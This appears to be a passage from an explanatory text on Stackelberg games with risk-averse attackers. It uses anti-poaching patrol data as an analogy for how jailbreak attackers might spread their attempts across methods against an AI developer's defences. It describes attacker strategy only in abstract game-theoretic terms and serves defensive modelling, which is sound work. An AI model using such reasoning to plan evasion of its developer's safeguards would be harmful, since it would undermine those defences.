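| 0.1 | 59.7 | 69.7 | 45 | D3 |

The best model changes when λ is about 0.017, where 70% of the attackers facing D1 choose a2. Wildlife agencies can estimate a parameter like λ because they have records of many attacks. A company with logs of attempted jailbreaks could try the same, though its logs would miss any attempts it didn't detect.

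Attackers may also spread their attempts on purpose. In Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, both sides face conditions that neither can predict, and each may dislike risk. One way to value an uncertain reward X is

ρ(X) = −(1/θ) × log(average of exp(−θX)),

where a higher θ means a stronger dislike of risk. Suppose one method earns 1 point in dry weather and nothing in wet weather, another does the reverse, and both kinds of weather are equally likely. With θ = 2, either method alone is worth 0.28 to the attacker. Splitting the effort evenly earns 0.5 whatever the weather, so the attacker strictly prefers to mix.

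Sinha tested the model with data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. More risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, which changed the best patrol plan. An attacker who expects a developer to patch a weakness next week, but doesn't know which one, has a similar reason to keep using both a1 and a2. The attacked model's failure rate would then be below its worst-case score, even if the attacker had studied it for months.
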